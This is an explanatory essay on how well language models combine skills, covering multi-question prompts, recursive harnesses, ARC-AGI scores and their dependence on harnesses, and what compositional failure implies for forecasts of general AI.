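Frontier models also lose accuracy when they have to do several things at once. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several of them in one prompt. No question depended on the answer to another. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell by about 7 percentage points when ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were put in one prompt.

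Li and colleagues found that this happened because the models reasoned less about each question. In a prompt with k questions, the reasoning per question was typically about its length when the question is asked alone, multiplied by k^−0.54, though the exponent varied between models and datasets. With ten questions, the multiplier is about 0.29, so a question that gets 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning by itself would get about 290. The accumulation of errors does not explain the result, because it makes a model less likely to get all ten questions right but shouldn't make it worse at any one of them. The prompts also stayed well within the length the models could handle.

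The models cut their reasoning by roughly the same proportion for every question. Easy questions had been getting more reasoning than they needed, but questions that needed long reasoning no longer got enough, and most of the errors were on these. Each model tended to fail the same questions regardless of group size, but different models had trouble with different questions. Accuracy did not drop on two datasets that needed little reasoning.

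This suggests that the models managed their effort poorly rather than losing any skill. In a more ordinary test, with random groups of six from the whole question set, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%, while that of a small model, R1 Qwen 7B, fell from 49.1% to 23.6%. Li and colleagues could avoid nearly all of the loss by putting the vulnerable questions in smaller groups, and with Claude Opus 5 this still used 24% fewer tokens than asking every question separately.

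How tasks fit together matters, as well as how many there are. *CDR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-cleaning tasks, reports that models did worse when they had to meet several separate requirements at once, as in removing personal information from a text. When models had to score a text on several criteria and get every score right, performance dropped most for those that were best at single criteria. But in a task where one fine-grained step caused most of the difficulty, combining the steps lowered performance only slightly further.

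### Letting software do the combining

A language model usually works inside a harness, the software that manages its context, tools and calls to other models. In a common design, the harness adds everything the model has done so far to the prompt at each turn. As the task gets longer, the prompt becomes less like anything in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues tested harnesses that avoid this by dividing a long task into pieces that resemble the training data.

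Zhang and colleagues concentrated on the Recursive Language Model, a harness that keeps a long text outside the prompt. The model writes programs that examine parts of the text and can call copies of a model, each with a fresh prompt. Suppose the task is to find the most common type of question in a list of thousands. The main model can write a program that cuts the list into short pieces, asks a copy to label the questions in each piece, and counts the labels. If the list is eight times longer, the same program makes eight times as many calls. No call receives an unusually long input, although the task as a whole is new. They call such a task "locally in-distribution".

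Researchers trained a model with 30 billion weights by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. For the largest increase, the training texts had at most 64,000 tokens and the test texts had 2 to 4 million. The model often did better in training without a harness than with the recursive harness, but without one, its performance on the long versions fell behind its performance in training. With the recursive harness, performance on the long versions closely followed performance in training.

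A simpler harness that let the model write programs but not call copies of itself also did well when a short program could solve the whole task, such as following links through a network. It did worse when each piece needed reading and judgement. The recursive harness also helped a model apply a strategy to a new subject. For example, after practising finding texts with a similar writing style, the model did better at finding similar mathematics problems.

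The training helped much less when the new tasks needed a different strategy. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on eight harder benchmarks that did not directly share the structure of the training tasks. Practice on short tasks raised the 30-billion-weight model's average score from 15.3 to 22.3, and that of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 46.1 to 48.5.

The researchers got a larger improvement, to 58.5, with more help. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from each benchmark and records of earlier attempts, and had it devise a strategy and practice tasks that the strategy would solve. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B on solutions to these tasks. As with the special networks for SCAN, some of the success is due to whoever worked out the strategy, here largely another language model.

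They also tested whether the trained model, RLM-27B, could solve four tasks in a row, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. They used 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time individually. If the tasks were independent, it should have completed about 0.975⁴, or 90%, of the sequences. It completed 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. The 90% estimate is probably too high, because the researchers had chosen tasks that the model did well on, and some of those successes may have been luck. Even so, 55.2% is the rate expected of a model that solves each task only 86% of the time.

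By default, the model worked through all four tasks in one growing record. Zhang and colleagues then trained it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, which raised its success rate to 77.5%. Suggesting this approach in the prompt without the training lowered the rate to 47.2%. When Qwen3.8-27B had not first learned to solve the individual tasks, its rate fell from 19.3% to 9.9% after the same extra training.

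### Is the network compositional, or the whole system?

Part of the recursive harness, its programming language, is a classical system in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. Its expressions are made of parts, and the computer operates on them according to their form. A loop that handles ten pieces of text will handle 10,000 without further learning. When the harness performs as well on long tasks as on short ones, it is therefore largely because of the programming language. A defender of the 1988 argument could point out that researchers got more dependable generalization by adding symbols.

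The network still has to write the program. The computer will run the loop correctly, but the network may choose a poor way to divide a new problem, and the copies may label pieces incorrectly. LANE's designers built in the procedure that replaces phrases with variables, whereas here the designers supplied a general programming language and the network had to learn how to use it.

The answer also depends on the purpose of the question. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain systematicity in people, who need no external program for it. If a network succeeds with the help of a harness, that does not show that the network itself is systematic. But someone who wants to know what an AI system can do has no reason to leave out the harness.

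The same harness can help one network and hinder another. On the eight benchmarks, before any further training, the recursive harness raised Qwen3.8-27B's average score from 30.5 to 46.1 but lowered the 30-billion-weight model's from 22.6 to 15.3. This fits the uneven results of Chen and colleagues' stack machine on SCAN. For now, the ability to combine skills seems to depend on both the network and the harness.

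## Does compositional failure bear on when general AI will arrive?

The software around a language model can make up for some of the network's weaknesses, so a network that combines skills badly may still be part of a system that works well. Some researchers nevertheless see compositional failure as a reason to think that general AI is far off. Their argument has four premises, which different people have defended:

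1. General AI needs compositional generalization. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, made it a "major focus" of a benchmark meant to track progress towards general AI.
2. Present systems lack it. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues called language models "still unreliable" at it.
3. More scale will not supply it. When ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit behind that benchmark, announced its launch, it headed a chart of the scores "Scale is Not Enough". Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue against the view that "scaling is all you need".
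4. The field needs a new idea, and finding one may take a long time. "AGI still needs new ideas", ARC Prize wrote in the same announcement, using the common abbreviation for artificial general intelligence. It gave no date. Marcus came closer to giving one in the title of a 2025 essay, *Game over. AGI is not imminent*.

Someone who accepts all four premises should expect general AI to arrive later than recent progress suggests. The plausibility of the first premise depends on what "general AI" means.

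### What would count as general AI?

ARC Prize considers a system generally intelligent if it can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", a definition it repeats in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The emphasis on efficiency comes from François Chollet, who created the benchmark. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*. OpenAI's definition roughly requires a system to outperform people at most economic work. A 2026 EconoTimes article notes that a high score on ARC Prize's puzzles does not show whether a model meets OpenAI's standard.

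The first premise follows almost directly from ARC Prize's definition, because a learner that cannot reuse what it knows has to learn each new skill from scratch, which is inefficient. OpenAI's definition supports the premise less directly, since a system could qualify by learning each kind of work separately if its training covered enough kinds. But ordinary work is full of new combinations. A lawyer drafting a contract combines familiar clauses for a client whose circumstances are new, and no training set can include every such case. So general AI needs some compositional generalization on either definition.

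General AI does not need perfect compositional generalization, since people don't have it. Lake and Baroni's participants got about a fifth of their answers wrong. If general AI requires the ability, it should therefore require about as much as people have.

The 1988 argument was about whether a network works like a human mind, which is a separate question from whether it can do a job. A pocket calculator is useful even though it does not add the way people do. The meta-trained network assigned new meanings to new words more consistently than Lake and Baroni's participants did. That made it a worse model of them, but it probably would have been more useful.

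Griffiths and colleagues point out that language models learn from trillions of words, while estimates for people range from 10 million to 100 million. Models that learn from as little text as people do are much less impressive. This need for data is strong evidence against language models as an account of how children learn. It is a weaker objection to using them for work, because a company can train a model once and run many copies, but it does matter for work where little data exists.

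### A puzzle with several rules at once

ARC-AGI, which Chollet introduced in 2019, is the collection of coloured-grid puzzles that inspired Compositional-ARC. The solver usually has to infer the rule from two to five pairs of grids. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and the puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge.

Most puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI had a single rule, such as "objects fall down". To test compositional generalization, Chollet and colleagues wrote puzzles with several interacting rules for the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

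One puzzle shows a rectangular frame with holes in it and some coloured objects. The solver has to do the following:

1. Crop the grid to the frame.
2. Match each object to the hole with the same shape.
3. Change the object's size until it fits.
4. Put it in the hole.

Suppose one of the objects is an L made of three cells, and the L-shaped hole is twice as wide and twice as tall. The solver has to replace each cell with a two-by-two block, so the L fills 12 cells of the answer. Cropping, matching and resizing are each easy to understand, but a solver that finds only two of the three rules gets the puzzle wrong.

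Other puzzles combine rules differently. In one, the solver stacks shapes at the left or right side of the grid, depending on a feature such as the colour of their outlines. In another, rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key, and the solver gives every shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The solver has to discover that there is a key before any of the other steps make sense.

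Together, people can solve every puzzle in the evaluation sets, because Chollet and colleagues dropped any that fewer than two people could solve. The average human score is lower, at 60% according to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*, and is the fairer figure to compare with a single model's.

### From zero to about the human average

The table shows scores on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, with cost per puzzle where ARC Prize or *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports it.

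| System | When | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, without written reasoning | March | 0.0 | $0.29 |
| o3 preview, low setting (estimate) | March | 4 | $200 |
| o3, medium setting | May | 3.0 | not given |
| NVARC, winner of that year's contest | end of year | 24.0 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | end of year | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with refinement software from Poetiq | end of year | 54 | $30 |
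| Average person | March | 60 | $17 |

Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise, so in May 2025 no system had shown that it could solve these puzzles. The contest score is hard to compare with the others because entrants had to solve 240 puzzles in 12 hours on four graphics chips without internet access, and because the organizers used a different hidden set for the final ranking.

In the spring of 2025, o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second. These early scores are consistent with a failure to combine rules, and ARC Prize reported that reasoning models could consistently find and apply a single rule but struggled when several rules interacted. However, the second version also has generally larger grids with more objects, and its designers removed puzzles that programs had solved in 2020 by brute-force search. Each of these changes would lower scores even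 if models combined rules well.

By March 2026, Mike Knoop, a co-author of the benchmark, was saying that its second version had saturated, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). He said AI had gone from noise to saturation on it in about a year, and he linked the change to models released in November and December 2025 that could write and run code in long sequences of steps. The scores in the table are too low to count as saturation, so he must have been using the word loosely or thinking of later results.

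### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the pairs of grids with turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game, while the best AI systems of the time scored below 1%. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

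In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The model has to work out the rules of each game in both cases. The harnesses differ in what the model remembers between turns:

- ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write.
- The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

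ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of the six, with scores in per cent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but had almost no effect with the adapter. The technology news site TNW notes in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also corrected a widely repeated comparison, which it had made itself, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol had used the Standard harness.

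The Standard harness figure is better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with that harness. For compositional generalization, the adapter's figure seems more informative. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only its written notes between turns, while the people in ARC Prize's tests had their ordinary memories. The adapter also gives the model no rules and no plan for dividing up a game, unlike the special networks for SCAN, whose designers supplied part of the answer.

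Other results suggest that memory had been holding scores down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled Sol's scores. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building AI agents, says that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The 99.95% is a vendor's own figure, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's.

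### What a high score shows about composition

The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is good evidence that systems built around neural networks can now find several interacting rules in a puzzle they have never seen and apply them together. The puzzles in the hidden sets are all different, and the designers removed any pair that a single program could probably solve, so memorized answers can't explain the scores.

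But as with the older benchmarks, the scores don't show which combinations were new to a pretrained model. ARC Prize has published 1,000 training puzzles, and AI companies can generate any number of similar ones. Training on them would give a model practice at combining cropping with resizing, or keys with stacking. Even if none of the hidden puzzles appeared in training, some of their pairs of rules probably would.

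ARC-AGI-3 is even harder to interpret, because a player who fails might have recombined rules badly, explored too little or misread the goal. Some of Astra's behaviour does look compositional. In a separate test where it could write and run programs, Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find its way, then added a second for the combat rules and a third for the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize cautions that this result reflects the model together with its tools, which the human players did not have.

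Astra also did well on efficiency, which matters for ARC Prize's definition of AGI. ARC Prize tested about 500 people and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. At maximum effort and with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96.0% of levels. But it had learned from vastly more data than a person has, so whether it acquires skills "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether that earlier training counts.

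ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, and lists open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement among the abilities it may test next. ARC Prize had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, which counts against reading this as moving the goalposts. It named combining rules as a gap in March 2025 but no longer describes it as missing. That weakens the second premise, at least for small, self-contained puzzles, but doesn't remove it, since Zhang and colleagues were writing after Astra's results.

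### Was a new idea needed?

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first version, support part of what Chollet and Marcus said about scale. From 2020 to early 2024, companies made their base language models more than 10,000 times larger, according to Chollet and colleagues, while the best score rose only from 20% to about 34%. The best entry in the 2024 contest then reached 55.5%, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000.

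Chollet and colleagues credit the jump to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a puzzle while solving it. It may write out chains of reasoning, search for a program that fits the examples or briefly retrain itself on them. Poetiq's software, which scored 54% on the second version, used refinement. Roughly, such a system proposes a program, runs it on the puzzle's example grids, compares the results with the correct ones and revises the program until they match.

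"Scale is not enough" was right about making pretrained models bigger and running them in the old way. The prediction that the next step needed new ideas was also right, but the expectation that this would hold AI back for long was wrong. When ARC Prize announced its 2025 winners, it wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI", but by then the score on the puzzles meant to show that need had risen from noise level to 54% in nine months.

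Each ARC puzzle comes with correct examples, so these methods can check a guess against them before submitting it. Most work allows no such check, since a draft contract, for example, cannot be tested against a correct answer. ARC is therefore close to the best case for refinement, and the speed of progress there may not carry over to other tasks.

Marcus has argued for longer than anyone else in this debate that networks need help from symbols. In a 2018 article, quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, he described deep learning as "one tool among many" rather than a "universal solvent". In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, reproduced on the website Neon Vagabond, he wrote, "We actually need both approaches". Neurosymbolic AI combines networks with explicit symbols and rules, and Belle and Marcus call it the most promising path to systems that reason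 robustly. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), the computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez similarly prefers it to ever more computing power.

Marcus's main recent example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he recalls a finding by Apple researchers that language models could solve the puzzle with a few disks but broke down with more. The same short rule solves it at every size. A player can move ten disks by moving the top nine to the spare peg, then moving the largest disk, then moving the nine on top of it.

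Models do fail at the Tower of Hanoi, but it isn't clear that they fail at composition. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish about 99% of the three-disk puzzles and 36% of the ten-disk ones, even if it understood the rule perfectly. A model that writes a program for the rule and runs it would not have this problem, which is Marcus's point about symbols.

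At a 2026 event described in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argued that pure language models will not achieve AGI without symbolic techniques. He added that AI companies had quietly begun to use such techniques, for example in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. If a language model that writes and runs programs counts as neurosymbolic, the idea he considers missing is already in commercial products, which makes it harder to use his view to predict a long delay. One Hacker News commenter accused him of retreating to the claim that language models need symbolic techniques from the bolder one that they are the wrong approach altogether. Another replied with the 2018 passage, which does show that he always wanted to keep deep learning.

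If AI instead needs an idea deeper than tool use, defenders of that idea should show that networks with tools fail in ways that a better combination would fix. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are some evidence of this, since training with the recursive harness helped much less on tasks that needed a new strategy.

### Does every new domain need its own data?

Zhang and colleagues also offer what seems to be the strongest remaining version of the argument. They write that unless systems can compose what they learn, "scaling will have slower returns than it should", because every new domain will need its own training data even when a model can already do each part of the task.

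A rough calculation shows how compositional failure increases the data a model needs. Suppose that each kind of work combines three skills out of a set of 20, which allows 1,140 kinds of work. A model that combines skills freely needs data on the 20 skills and enough examples to learn how they combine, while a model that cannot combine them at all needs data on all 1,140 kinds of work. If one more skill is added, the first model gains 190 new kinds of work, while the second gains each of these only after somebody collects data for it. Real systems are somewhere in between.

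In this version of the argument, networks might still reach general AI, but each further step takes more resources than it would for a system that composed well. This version doesn't depend on any single benchmark, so a high score on ARC-AGI does not refute it.

Part of the evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of whether a practised strategy transfers to a new subject. In one pairing, a model practised identifying the stance of social media posts and then had to find errors in transcripts from language models. The model improved at the practice tasks about as fast without a harness as with one, but little of the improvement carried over to the new subject without the harness. Much more carried over with the recursive harness. The tests used three such pairings and one fairly small model, so they don't show how much of their improvement larger models would lose when the subject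 changes.

The training of RLM-27B, on the other hand, suggests that data for a new domain may be easy to produce. The model trained on about 9,500 worked solutions to practice tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 devised. For three of the eight benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's calls to other models with prepared answers, so even generating the practice data took little computing. If companies can automate this process, the need for domain-specific data slows progress much less. But Claude had examples from each benchmark to work from, and it's harder to see how this would work in a job where nobody has written down what a good answer looks like.

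The history of language models is the best reason to doubt that the effect will be large. They kept failing laboratory tests of composition while their other abilities improved. In July 2026 OpenAI was "puzzled" by Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, because the same model had solved a longstanding mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. In November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. There is little sign that poor composition has stopped models from taking on harder work.

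Broad training data, written steps and tools may be enough for general AI in practice. None of them makes a network systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 sense, but OpenAI's definition of general AI doesn't require that.

The argument would be stronger if the easy gains came first. Companies began with domains such as programming and mathematics, where examples are plentiful and a computer can check the answers. Much of the remaining work has neither advantage and includes the rare combinations on which networks do worst. If the next gains have to come from that work, returns could fall even though they have not fallen yet. The scores above do not test this.

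### How much weight should a forecast give it?

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask when machines will outperform people at particular tasks, or at all of them, but not how much of the expected wait respondents attribute to poor composition. Forecasts that extend a trend usually don't mention composition either. But models combined skills badly throughout the period in which the trend was measured, so the trend already includes any slowdown this caused. Adding a delay for compositional failure therefore counts the same weakness twice, unless there is reason to think it will matter more in the future than it did in the past.

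Suppose compositional failure leads a forecaster to give a 20% chance that general AI needs an idea nobody has yet, and she thinks finding it would add ten years. Her average forecast should move later by 0.2 × 10 = 2 years. Her most likely date may not move at all, because nothing has changed in the other 80% of cases. Compositional failure would then make very late arrival more likely without making early arrival much less likely.

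People who built tests for this obstacle have a mixed record as forecasters. Knoop says that ARC finds gaps in ability before models close them and become economically useful, and models did beat the second version at about the time that coding agents improved. But two of ARC Prize's forecasts underestimated AI. In March 2025 it guessed that the most expensive version of o3 might score 15% to 20% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle, and by the end of the year a system was scoring 54% for $30 per puzzle. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, it also expected that AI would need many more actions than people even when it succeeded, but Astra disproved this within six months.

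How long it takes to find a new idea also depends on who is looking. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the company's own measure of how far a model can advance AI research. A company's rating of its own product is weak evidence of how much research a model can do. But if the rating is even roughly right, past waits for new ideas are a poor guide to the next one, because models that still combine skills unreliably would be helping to look for a fix.
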